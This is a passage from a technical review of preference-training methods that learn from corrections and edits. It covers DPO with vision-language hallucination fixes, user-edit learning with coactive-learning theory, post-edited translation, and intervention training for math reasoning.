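If the trained policy gives some probability to an answer that the reference model gives almost none, the fraction inside the logarithm becomes very large, and the divergence goes to infinity as the reference model's probability approaches zero. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can never learn a chosen answer whose probability under the reference model is near zero.

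This is correct for a probability of exactly zero, but a language model assigns every possible text at least a tiny probability. The KL penalty is therefore finite, and it grows only logarithmically as that probability shrinks. Suppose the reference model assigns a corrected description a probability of $10^{-20}$. A policy that wrote this description half the time would have a KL divergence of about 22, which subtracts 2.2 from the reward when $\beta$ is 0.1.

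A moderate preference is enough to outweigh that penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge prefers the correction to another answer 99 times out of 100 if its reward is 4.6 higher. If the correction has that advantage over every other answer, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the formula for the ideal policy multiplies its weight relative to theirs by $e^{46}$, or about $10^{20}$, and the ideal policy writes the correction half the time.

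A probability of $10^{-20}$ is also not unusual for a long text. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a policy's own 200-token sample has a probability of about $10^{-20}$, so a fixed threshold that excludes unusual corrections may exclude such samples too. Yang and colleagues measure the average log-probability per token, which avoids this problem.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, restate the argument in terms of reweighting. They argue that DPO multiplies the reference probabilities by a bounded factor, so a negligible probability stays negligible. But a bounded factor can still be as large as $10^{20}$. They also derive an inequality under which a hallucinated word that starts out more likely than the correct words stays more likely after off-policy training. The inequality does not apply to the word in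 the training example, so it does not rule out learning a correction that the data contain.

Yang and colleagues also argue from the weight $\sigma(-\beta M)$, which shrinks DPO's updates as the margin $M$ grows. They expect the first update on an unlikely chosen answer to raise its log-ratio so much that this weight drops almost to zero while the answer is still too unlikely for the policy to produce.

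With $\beta = 0.1$, however, the margin must reach 46 before the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.01. By then, the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one would have grown by a factor of $10^{20}$, which is very unlikely to happen in a single small step. For example, if a correction consists of one word with a probability of one in a million, making that word almost certain raises its log-probability by 13.8. If nothing else changes, the weight is still 0.20.

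The updates could more plausibly shrink too soon if DPO widened the margin mainly by lowering the probability of the original description. The model would then learn an unlikely correction more slowly, but could still learn it.

### Fine-tuning on the corrections before DPO

Yang and colleagues' method, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), makes the corrections more likely under the model before DPO begins. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 prompts about images. GPT-4V, a stronger vision-language model, compares each answer with the image and a reference answer, scores every sentence for accuracy, and revises wrong sentences as little as possible. LLaVA then trains for two epochs with SFT on the revised and reference answers. The resulting model is both the starting point and the reference model for four epochs of DPO, which raises the probability of the revised and reference answers relative to LLaVA's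 original answers.

The method also modifies DPO by weighting sentences by their scores, training the model to assign a correct answer a lower probability when part of the image is masked, and penalising any fall in the chosen answers' probability. Without the masked-image term, the 7-billion-parameter model got stuck repeating itself in 15.7% of descriptions, compared with 0.6% with the full method.

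GPT-4V sometimes made more than minimal revisions, because its instructions also let it supply essential missing information. In one example, LLaVA describes a man playing a video game in a living room. GPT-4V changes a potted plant to a vase with flowers, says where the vase stands, and adds a sentence about Christmas decorations. Yang and colleagues mark parts of GPT-4V's feedback on this image as hallucinated.

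To test the SFT step, they trained with and without it, and the table also includes SFT alone. AMBER is a benchmark of 1,004 images. Its hallucination rate, like CHAIR-S, is the share of descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

| Training | AMBER rate, 7B | CHAIR-S, 7B | AMBER rate, 13B | CHAIR-S, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| SFT only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
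| DPO only | 22.6% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.3% |

Adding SFT before DPO roughly halved the hallucination rate in every column. But DPO without SFT also reduced hallucination, cutting the 7B model's CHAIR-S by more than half. The models therefore learned something useful from the corrections even when SFT had not first made those corrections more likely.

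It is less clear that SFT helped by making the corrections on-policy. SFT is extra training on correct descriptions, with an initial learning rate 20 times that of DPO, and it reduced hallucinations by itself. On AMBER, SFT alone lowered the 7B model's hallucination rate by 11.5 points, and DPO alone by 12.1. Together they lowered it by 23.1 points, close to the 23.6 expected if their effects simply added up. For the 13B model, the combined reduction was 19.0 points, while the separate reductions added up to 14.7, so SFT may have made DPO more effective for that model.

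Yang and colleagues also measured how far each step moved the 7B model, using 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily. The average KL divergence per token between the trained model and the original was 0.039 after DPO alone and 0.276 after SFT alone. They interpreted the small movement under DPO as a sign that the KL penalty was restricting the policy. However, SFT did not let DPO make larger changes. DPO after SFT moved the policy only 0.025 from its new starting point, which was enough to halve the AMBER rate.

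One explanation is that DPO mainly taught the models what to leave out. DPO alone barely changed the average log-probability of the revised answers, yet hallucinations fell. AMBER's coverage score, the percentage of an image's objects that the description mentions, also fits this explanation. For the 7B model, SFT raised coverage from 51.6 to 52.8, and DPO after SFT lowered it to 47.9. Yang and colleagues accept that their models became slightly conservative. In one of their examples, the trained model describes a young man sitting on concrete steps but no longer mentions the phone in his hand.

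### Corrections written by the model itself

A policy can also write its own corrections if its errors are identified first. AVES-DPO, the method introduced in *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026), takes this approach, again with LLaVA-1.5 as the policy.

LLaVA describes an image, and a parser breaks the description into objects, attributes and relationships. Two object detectors check whether each object is present. If they disagree, the decision goes to two versions of Qwen3-VL, a much newer vision-language model with 30 to 32 billion parameters. The Qwen models also check attributes and relationships, and may suggest replacements from a fixed list. An element counts as hallucinated only if both checkers agree.

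LLaVA receives the list of errors and rewrites its description to remove or replace them. It then adds other details visible in the image. The new version goes through the same checks, and LLaVA tries again if they detect a hallucination. The researchers discard the sample after three failed rounds for the 7B model or five for the 13B model. They use the final version as the chosen answer and the original description as the rejected one.

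Lim and colleagues tested the idea that self-corrections suit the policy better on 200 hallucinated descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. GPT-4V corrected and expanded each description, and so did LLaVA with the checkers' help. For each correction, the researchers calculated

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{1}{L_c}\log \pi(y_{\text{corrected}} \mid x) - \frac{1}{L_o}\log \pi(y_{\text{original}} \mid x)$$

where $\pi$ is LLaVA before training and $L_c$ and $L_o$ are the lengths of the two texts in tokens. A negative value means that the corrected text is less likely per token than the original. GPT-4V's corrections had clearly negative values, while LLaVA's own were centred near zero.

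However, the averages mostly reflect the style of the whole text, and the corrected words barely affect them. Suppose a reviser changes one word in a 100-token description, replacing a word of probability 0.5 with one of probability one in a million. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the average log-probability falls by only 0.13. A strictly minimal edit by GPT-4V could therefore also score close to zero. GPT-4V's low scores here are probably due largely to its instruction to enrich the description, which let it write new text in its own style.

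Training on 5,200 self-corrected pairs lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S from 51.4% to 12.2%. Its accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions rose from 78.8% to 82.3%, with the largest gain on relationships between objects. But its descriptions mentioned fewer of the objects in the images, as measured by AMBER's coverage score.

| Training pairs | CHAIR-S | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 50.5 |
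| 600 | 38.6% | 48.3 |
| 2,600 | 22.6% | 44.4 |
| 5,200 | 12.2% | 40.8 |
| 10,900 | 10.6% | 37.8 |

Coverage fell with every increase in data, and beyond 5,200 pairs hallucinations decreased little. The drop in coverage is surprising because the enrichment step was meant to keep descriptions detailed. The filter may be responsible. A description passes only if the checkers find no hallucination in it, so cautious descriptions are more likely to pass, and the policy learns from those that do.

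The 13B model showed a similar trade-off. Its CHAIR-S fell from 50.4% to 11.3%, but its coverage also fell, from 51.3 to 40.4. Its score on MME, a test of general visual ability, dropped from 1,528 to 1,364, and its score for reading text in images fell by almost half. The 7B model's overall MME score rose slightly.

OPA-DPO, which relies on GPT-4V's corrections, lost much less coverage than AVES-DPO. It lowered the 7B model's hallucination rate on AMBER to 11.6% with a coverage of 47.9, while AVES-DPO reached 12.6% with a coverage of 40.8. Figures from different teams are only roughly comparable, since even the same published model can get very different scores from each team. But these results are no evidence that a policy must write its own corrections to learn from them.

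### Does the author matter if the content stays the same?

Lim and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,200 pairs with GPT-4V's corrections and obtained a CHAIR-S of 38.4%, much worse than the 12.2% they obtained with LLaVA's own corrections. They attribute the difference to distribution mismatch. Even after training on GPT-4V's corrections, LLaVA tended to assign them no higher probability per token than its original descriptions.

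But the two sets differed in accuracy as well as authorship. LLaVA worked from the checkers' list of errors, and the researchers discarded any description that kept failing the checks. They do not describe such a list or filter for GPT-4V, which also hallucinates. On the same benchmark, GPT-4V's own descriptions had a CHAIR-S of 29.0%, and correcting them using the checkers lowered it only to 23.9%.

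The checks matter for LLaVA too. When Lim and colleagues used the checkers to correct LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions without training it, CHAIR-S fell only from 51.4% to 40.2%, so much of the training data's accuracy must have come from the repeated checking and discarding. Lim and colleagues describe the corrections as drawing on the model's intrinsic knowledge. The wording was LLaVA's own, but the knowledge of what was wrong came from the detectors and Qwen3-VL.

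Yu, Xu and colleagues ran a different comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, starting with pairs of the model's own samples. In each pair, a trained classifier had labelled one sample as free of hallucination and the other as hallucinated. DPO on these pairs gave a CHAIR-S of 13.7%. Replacing each chosen sample with the dataset's reference answer, while keeping the same rejected samples, gave 24.3%. The reference answers were therefore less useful, but training on them still roughly halved CHAIR-S from the 48.7% at the start of this stage. Here too, the replacement changed the content, length and level of detail as well as the source of the answer.

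*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing authorship alone. Its method, SENTINEL, builds a description one sentence at a time. The policy samples several candidates for the next sentence, and two object detectors sort them into correct and hallucinated. SENTINEL pairs a correct candidate with a hallucinated one as preference data, then adds a correct sentence to the description before the policy samples the next. Nobody edits the text, but the two texts in a pair differ only in their last sentence.

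The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,600 such pairs. They then told GPT-4 to reword both sentences in every pair, changing the tone, structure and word choice without adding information or altering the meaning, and trained a second model on the reworded pairs. MM-Vet, in the table, is a test of general visual ability.

| Training data | CHAIR-S | Accuracy on AMBER questions | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
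| None | 52.7% | 71.5% | 31.1 |
| The policy's own sentences | 4.3% | 76.1% | 32.6 |
| The same sentences reworded by GPT-4 | 4.8% | 75.0% | 31.3 |

Rewording made almost no difference to hallucinations in descriptions. CHAIR-S differed by half a point, or one or two descriptions out of 300. Rewording did remove most of the small gain on MM-Vet and about a quarter of the gain on AMBER's questions. Peng and colleagues see these results as support for using the policy's own wording, and found that the reworded sentences were much less likely under the policy. But if low probability were the main obstacle to learning from outside text, CHAIR-S should have worsened far more.

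GPT-4 reworded both the chosen and the rejected sentences, so its style did not distinguish them. When GPT-4V corrects a description and the policy's original is the rejected answer, the chosen and rejected answers differ consistently in style, as they did when Llama trained on fresh answers by GPT-4-turbo and got worse. This consistent difference may therefore do more harm than unfamiliar wording itself. Rewording only the chosen sentences would test this, but Peng and colleagues did not try it.

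They did test how much of the description should differ when the policy writes both versions. They built 8,600 pairs of complete descriptions, and each pair had one description with as few hallucinations as possible and one with as many as possible. Standard DPO on these gave a CHAIR-S of 10.1%, compared with 4.3% for the single-sentence pairs. CHAIR-S rose to 14.3% when the sentences before each single-sentence pair were hallucinated instead of correct, which suggests that the policy learns most from a choice between a right and a wrong sentence when everything before it is accurate.

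LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and newer models make fewer of these errors to begin with. Peng and colleagues also applied their method to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using new sentences sampled from that model. Its CHAIR-S fell from 15.0% to 4.7%, and its scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

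## Learning from the edits users make

Researchers commissioned the corrections in the image experiments, but people who use a model to draft an email or a summary often correct the draft before they send it. Unlike Llama 3's annotators, they make these edits for their own purposes. A company that runs a drafting tool can log the request, the draft and the final text. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues worked out what a developer can learn from these logs and tested their conclusions on simulated users.

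### Demonstration, preference or cost

A developer can use the same log entry in three ways. The edited text can serve as a demonstration for SFT, and the edited text and the draft can form a preference pair for DPO. The developer can also treat the amount of editing as a penalty, by training a second model to predict how much editing any draft would need and then using reinforcement learning to reduce the predicted amount.

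If a user changes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" to "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the edit distance is one word, which gives the model no information about which word was wrong or what should replace it.

These uses also treat unedited drafts differently. SFT reinforces them, and a cost model is trained to predict zero edit cost for them. DPO gets no training signal from them, because the two answers in the pair are identical and their terms in the loss cancel. But if a user overlooks an error, SFT and the cost model both treat the draft as a success.

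### The balance equation

In Misra and colleagues' setup, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes a draft $y$ in response to a request $x$. The user turns it into $y'$ with probability $q(y' \mid x, y)$, where $y'$ may equal $y$. The cost $c(x,y)$ is the average edit distance between the draft $y$ and what users turn it into. The ideal policy keeps this cost low without straying far from the reference model, and has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with the cost as a negative reward:

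$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

DPO also needs preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the usual analysis, the policy writes two answers independently and a judge compares them. Here the user writes the second answer while looking at the first, so the usual justification doesn't apply. Misra and colleagues replace it with an assumption about how users edit, which they call the balance equation:

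$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If the ideal policy is eight times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, users must be eight times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as to change $y'$ into $y$.

The Bradley–Terry model follows in a few lines. A log can contain the two texts $y$ and $y'$ as a pair for two reasons: the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the model wrote $y'$ and the user changed it to $y$. The probability that $y'$ is the preferred text is the share of such pairs that arose in the first way:

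$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, q(y \mid y')}$$

(The request $x$ is the same throughout, so these lines omit it.) The balance equation allows $\pi^*(y')$ and $\pi^*(y)$ to replace the two editing probabilities:

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \pi^*(y') + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, \pi^*(y)}$$

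Substituting the formula for the ideal policy puts the product $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')/Z$ in every term, so it cancels:

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{e^{-c(y')/\beta}}{e^{-c(y')/\beta} + e^{-c(y)/\beta}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y) - c(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This is a Bradley–Terry model in which the text that needs less editing is more likely to be preferred. The paper's main text gives the result as $\sigma(c(y) - c(y'))$, without $\beta$, but the proof in its appendix keeps it.

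A small example shows that $\beta$ matters. Suppose the reference model writes the Sydney sentence 80% of the time and the Canberra sentence 20% of the time. Users change "Sydney" to "Canberra" in 80% of cases and carelessly change "Canberra" to "Sydney" in 10%. Each edit changes one word, so the average edit costs are 0.8 for the Sydney sentence and 0.1 for the Canberra sentence. Users make the correct change at eight times the rate of the wrong one, so the ideal policy writes "Canberra" eight times as often as "Sydney", or 89% of the time. The reference model writes "Canberra" only a quarter as often as "Sydney", so $e^{0.7/\beta}$ must equal 32, which makes $\beta$ about 0.20.

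In the log, users change "Sydney" to "Canberra" in 64% of entries and do the reverse in 2%, so "Canberra" is the preferred answer in 97% of these pairs. The formula with $\beta$ gives $\sigma(0.7/0.20)$, which is also 97%. Without $\beta$ it gives $\sigma(0.7)$, or 67%.

The correction also affects the training loss. The ideal policy minimises this loss only if the coefficient that multiplies the log-ratios in DPO is 1, which is the case analysed in the appendix. The experiments used standard DPO with a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.5, which lets the policy move further from the reference model for the same preferences.

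The balance equation is a demanding assumption because the ideal policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model might write, so any edit that users sometimes make must also sometimes happen in reverse. A user who changes "Sydney" to "Canberra" but never the reverse violates the equation. "Canberra" is then the preferred answer in every such pair, and DPO can always lower its loss by widening the margin. For this reason, Berger and colleagues trained on their post-edits with IPO, which stops at a fixed margin.

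To show that the assumption can hold, Misra and colleagues construct a user who switches to the best answer with a fixed probability and otherwise picks any answer at random. This user ignores the draft, so the example provides little evidence about whether the assumption holds for light editing, where the draft determines most of the final text.

### When each use of an edit should win

Misra and colleagues prove a theorem about each use. With unlimited data, SFT reproduces the texts that exist after one round of editing. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest probability, over all drafts, that a user turns the draft into the best answer. One round of editing then multiplies the distance between the drafts and the ideal policy by at most $1 - \gamma$. More data cannot remove the remaining distance, so SFT is the best choice only if users usually reach the best answer or if the drafts were already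 nearly ideal.

DPO has no such limit if the balance equation holds. With enough pairs, the trained policy gets as close to the ideal as the developer wants. The number of pairs needed depends on coverage, meaning how well the logged pairs reveal mistakes a trained policy might make in its own writing. More pairs are also needed if training can move the policy far from the reference model.

The theorem about costs requires that the reference model already gives the ideal policy's most likely answers reasonably often, and that the cost is simple enough to learn from the logs. It doesn't require the balance equation. To avoid exploiting errors in the cost model, the method assumes the highest cost consistent with the data. Misra and colleagues say calculating this is impractical in general, and they didn't test the method.

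The Canberra example shows how SFT and DPO differ. The table also includes users who make both kinds of change a quarter as often, and shows the share of "Canberra" answers after training on unlimited logs. DPO's coefficient is 1, as in the theory.

| How often users change "Sydney" | How often users change "Canberra" | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 82% | 89% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 36% | 89% |

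SFT suffers when users leave most mistakes alone, because it trains the model to repeat them. DPO ignores the unedited drafts, and the ratio of correct to wrong changes is the same for both groups of users. But only 16.5% of the second group's drafts produce a usable pair, compared with 66% of the first group's, so DPO would need four times as many log entries from the second group to get the same number of pairs.

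SFT can also reach the ideal policy if the developer repeats the process. In each round, the latest policy writes drafts, users edit them, and training on the edits moves the policy closer to the ideal. With the second group of users, five rounds would raise the share of "Canberra" answers from 20% to 70%. Misra and colleagues prove that the average shortfall under this scheme eventually goes to zero.

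### Coactive learning, the older theory

The idea that a system can learn from slight improvements is older than chat models. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies systems whose users respond to each result with a somewhat better one. Its examples include a user correcting a machine translation and a user clicking on the second and fourth results of a search, which suggests that those two should have come first.

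Let $U(y)$ be the value of a result to the user, $y$ the result the system offered, $\bar y$ the user's improvement and $y^{\text{best}}$ the best possible result. The theory assumes that the improvement closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap:

$$U(\bar y) - U(y) \ge \alpha\,\big[U(y^{\text{best}}) - U(y)\big]$$

The system doesn't need to know $\alpha$ and never observes $U$ itself. It describes each result by a list of features $\phi$, scores it with a list of weights $w$, and offers the result with the highest score. After the user responds, it updates the weights:

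$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(\bar y) - \phi(y)$$

Features that the two results share cancel, as the shared opening of an edited pair does under DPO. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that if $U$ is a weighted sum of the features, with true weights $w_*$, the average shortfall from the best result after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{2R\,\|w_*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $R$ is the maximum length of the feature list, treated as a vector. The shortfall goes to zero even if users never supply the best result, but weak improvements slow the learning down. Users who close a tenth of the gap would need 25 times as many rounds to reach the same bound as users who close half of it.

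The proof compares how fast the weights grow with how fast the value of users' improvements adds up. The system always offers the result with the highest score, so an update can never point in the same direction as the current weights, and the weights' length therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Each improvement a user makes moves the weights towards $w_*$ by exactly the value it added. The total value of all the users' improvements therefore can't grow faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average improvement left for users to make must shrink. A version of the bound for imperfect users adds a term for responses that fall short of the assumed improvement.

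Shivaswamy and Joachims checked whether real behaviour fits the assumption, using records of 16 students answering questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the original list, then used human assessors' relevance rankings to compare the two lists. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Clicks were still informative when the researchers had reversed the top ten results.

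The fraction $\alpha$ measures something different from $\gamma$. A user who always fixes half the faults in a draft, and never all of them, has an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 but a $\gamma$ of zero. For this user, the theorem about SFT doesn't guarantee any improvement, but coactive learning still converges. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extended the theory to experts who can make only small, local improvements, and measured success by how much work the experts had to do.

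In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) developed a theoretical basis for applying coactive learning to language models. Their paper predates the work of Misra and colleagues, who write that they know of no earlier theory of learning from edits. Tucker and colleagues make the same distinction between using an edit as a demonstration and as a preference. An edited text is rarely a gold standard, but to serve as a preference it only has to be better than the draft.

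### Simulated users in PRELUDE

Misra and colleagues took their test tasks from PRELUDE, a framework introduced in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises documents or writes emails from notes for a user simulated by GPT-4. The user's preferences depend on the type of document, such as bullet points in summaries of encyclopedia pages and emojis in summaries of research papers. The model doesn't know the type of document or the preferences, and sees only how the user edits each draft.

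Gao and colleagues kept GPT-4 fixed rather than training it on these edits, and prompted it to write a short description of the preference behind each one. For a new document, their method, CIPHER, retrieves the descriptions from similar documents and adds a summary of them to the prompt. They argue that training a separate model for every user would be expensive and might undo the safety testing done before release.

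Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Inferring a single style description from the early edits and applying it to every document produced worse summaries than not learning at all, because the right style for one type of document was wrong for another.

Gao and colleagues also had three people edit 20 summaries, some by CIPHER and some by a model that knew the preferences. The people changed an average of 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries and 98 in the others. But they were told which preferences to apply, so the test doesn't show how people edit to suit their own preferences.

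### Strong and weak users

Misra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 20,000 logged summaries and 10,000 emails. Qwen3 32B simulated two kinds of user. The strong user revised each draft to satisfy every hidden preference, while the weak user satisfied only a random subset. A weak user might shorten a summary but leave it in the wrong style.

After training, each model wrote 200 new texts, which the strong user always edited. The table gives the average edit distance in words divided by the length of the draft (lower is better), so 0.95 means almost one edit for every word.

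| Training | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO plus SFT loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The SFT results fit the theory. Training on the strong user's edits reduced the editing of summaries by 43%, but training on the weak user's edits hardly reduced it. DPO on emails gave the same result with either user, which also fits, since DPO doesn't depend on $\gamma$.

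The results comparing SFT and DPO are less consistent. DPO beat SFT on emails even with the strong user, whose edits should suit SFT best. On summaries, DPO trained on the strong user's edits produced drafts that needed more editing than the untrained model's. DPO did better than SFT with the weak user, at 0.83 against 0.93, but the SFT result had a standard deviation of 0.19 across three runs. When Misra and colleagues tested the same trained models with Llama 3.3 70B as the user, DPO scored 0.78 and SFT scored 0.77.

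These figures also make DPO look better than it was. Models trained with DPO, alone or with the SFT loss, tended to repeat text until they reached the 1,000-token limit, whatever settings the researchers tried. The researchers therefore cut off every output, from all methods, once it began repeating a stretch of 200 characters. Without this trimming, users would have had much more to delete from the DPO models' outputs. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause of the repetition.

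The combined loss gave by far the best summaries with both users, which none of the three theorems predicts. The SFT loss may have helped by counteracting likelihood displacement. On emails, the combined loss was no better than DPO with the strong user and clearly worse with the weak one. Misra and colleagues suspect that they weighted the SFT loss poorly. They picked the settings that gave held-out edited texts the highest probability, but those settings may not produce the drafts that need the least editing.

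Some errors remained even with the combined loss. In one case the user wanted a paper summarised with foreshadowing and emojis, but the model wrote a series of questions and answers. It had learned a format that this user likes for other documents.

The method in the last row of the table also tries to reduce the amount of editing, but in a simpler way than reinforcement learning. For each new request, it chooses between the models trained with SFT, DPO and the combined loss. It favours the model whose outputs have needed the least editing so far, but also gives some preference to models it has rarely tried. This never gave the best result, because the system has to use worse models for some requests. But it avoided the largest failures of SFT and DPO, and a developer could use it without knowing in advance whether users are strong or weak.

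Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work. People may edit less consistently than Qwen3, which received an explicit list of preferences for every edit.

### Edit distance as a measure of preference

These experiments also measure success by edit distance, so it matters whether edit distance reflects what users want. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) tested this on PRELUDE in *PREDICT*. They gave a writing model every possible subset of a user's true preferences and checked whether users edited less when the subset was more complete. A perfect measure would have a correlation of −1 with the quality of the subset. For edit distance, the correlation was −0.44, or −0.48 after adjusting for length in much the same way as Misra and colleagues. For emails alone, it was only −0.25.

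A judge model that scored each text against each true preference did better than edit distance, with a correlation of 0.58 (the sign should be positive, since higher scores are better). When the user wrote a new text instead of editing the model's, the judge did about as well, but edit distance did much worse, with a correlation of −0.17. The amount of editing therefore carries some information about preferences, but most of it is lost when the two texts are written independently.

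Edit distance can be a poor measure of how well an output matches what a user wants. In one example, GPT-4o summarized an encyclopedia article on hot dogs three times, writing two haikus from identical prompts and then a single plain sentence. The first haiku was 17 edits from the second but only 16 from the plain sentence. If a user asked for a haiku and wanted the first one, edit distance would rank the plain sentence slightly above the second haiku.

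Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also found that a draft can influence the person editing it. In their example, the model wrongly infers that the user prefers a question-and-answer format and writes the hot dog summary that way. The simulated user, who wants a style suited to young children, simplifies the language but keeps the questions. When the same user writes a summary from scratch, it has no questions.

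This affects the choice of training method. SFT on the edited summary would teach the model to keep writing questions and answers, a format nobody asked for. DPO would reinforce the format much less, because the original and edited summaries share it. But DPO would not teach the model to drop the format either, so the mistake could persist through many rounds of editing.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues responded by removing editing from their own benchmark, PLUME, in which the user writes every text independently. That gives a cleaner record of what the user wants, but a user who has to write the whole text gains nothing from the assistant.

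### What human post-edits taught a translation model

Berger and colleagues trained the model Tower-Base on machine translations that human post-editors had corrected. The English-to-German data consist of Wikipedia sentences, and the English-to-Russian data come from Microsoft's work on translating Office. In both cases, an existing translation system had produced the original translations, so the corrections fix that system's mistakes rather than Tower-Base's.

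The researchers first checked whether Tower-Base already gave the corrections a higher average log-probability per token than the original outputs, leaving out sentences that the post-editor hadn't changed. The corrected version scored higher in 57.8% of the German test pairs and 59.5% of the Russian ones, not far above chance.

The table shows how training changed this. The gap is the average log-probability per token of the post-edit minus that of the machine translation.

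| Training | German, post-edit preferred | German gap | Russian, post-edit preferred | Russian gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 0.049 | 59.5% | 0.161 |
| SFT | 61.7% | 0.073 | 57.2% | 0.133 |
| IPO | 68.3% | 0.134 | 62.3% | 0.217 |
| IPO plus SFT loss | 67.6% | 0.124 | 62.3% | 0.240 |
| SFT, then IPO | 69.9% | 0.157 | 63.0% | 0.263 |
| SFT, then IPO plus SFT loss | 69.3% | 0.150 | 68.4% | 0.419 |

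The Russian test set is small, and each percentage has a margin of error of almost five points, so most of the differences there could be due to chance. The German results are clearer and show that the preference loss taught the model to tell the two versions apart much better than SFT did.

SFT trained only on the post-edits, but it made both the post-edits and the machine translations more likely. The two texts share most of their words, so raising the probability of one tends to raise that of the other. In Russian, the machine translations gained more than the post-edits, which is why the gap between them shrank. IPO alone made both less likely. On the German data, SFT followed by IPO made the post-edits more likely than before training, while the machine translations stayed near or below their original probability.

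Post-editors had left 57% of the Russian training sentences unchanged, compared with 6% of the German ones. SFT used all the Russian examples, but IPO, like DPO, gets no gradient from a pair of identical texts, so it could learn from fewer than half of them. This probably contributed to IPO's poor Russian translations, along with Tower-Base's initial inability to do the task.

On the same automatic quality measure as before, adding the SFT loss to IPO raised the Russian score to 93.73, about the same as SFT alone. Running SFT first and then the combined loss gave the best score in both languages, 97.57 for German and 94.76 for Russian, compared with 97.01 and 93.78 for the human post-edits. Although the trained German model translated well by this measure, it still gave the uncorrected translation a higher probability than the human correction in about 30% of the test pairs.

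## Replacing one step or one token in a chain of reasoning

A developer can check whether an edit improves a solution to a math problem, whereas only the user can say whether rewording an email improved it. To check, the developer replaces one step of a failed solution, lets the model continue from there many times, and counts how often it reaches the known answer. Researchers have used this check to choose which edits to train on and to measure how much a single step or token matters.

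### Rewards for the final answer

Developers usually train models to reason by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy writes $n$ solutions to a problem, and each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A(x, y_i) = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(x, y_j)$$

Training makes every step of a solution more likely if the solution's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.125. If a failed attempt has 60 sound steps and one error, training penalises all 61 steps. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal.

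*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports both difficulties in olympiad-level mathematics. At the start of reinforcement learning on the training problems, more than 80% of the groups contained no correct solution. More than 60% of the first errors in failed solutions came after the 50th step.

A process reward model, which scores each step separately, would locate the error more precisely. But such models are expensive to train, and a low score for a step doesn't supply a better one. A corrected step both shows where the error is and supplies a replacement.

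### How Intervention Training works

In Intervention Training (InT), the model being trained corrects its own failed solutions. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The model receives a problem, its failed solution and a correct reference solution, with instructions to act as a teacher helping a student. It checks the failed solution step by step until it finds the first critical error, a factual or logical mistake that no later step repairs. It then writes one replacement step in the student's voice. The method relies on the fact that comparing a solution with a correct one is easier than solving the problem.

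One problem is to find the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating cycle. The policy answered infinity, on the grounds that a sequence with finitely many different blocks must eventually repeat. Its replacement step was to consider sequences of 0s and 1s, such as the Fibonacci word, which never becomes periodic but has exactly $k+1$ different blocks of length $k$.

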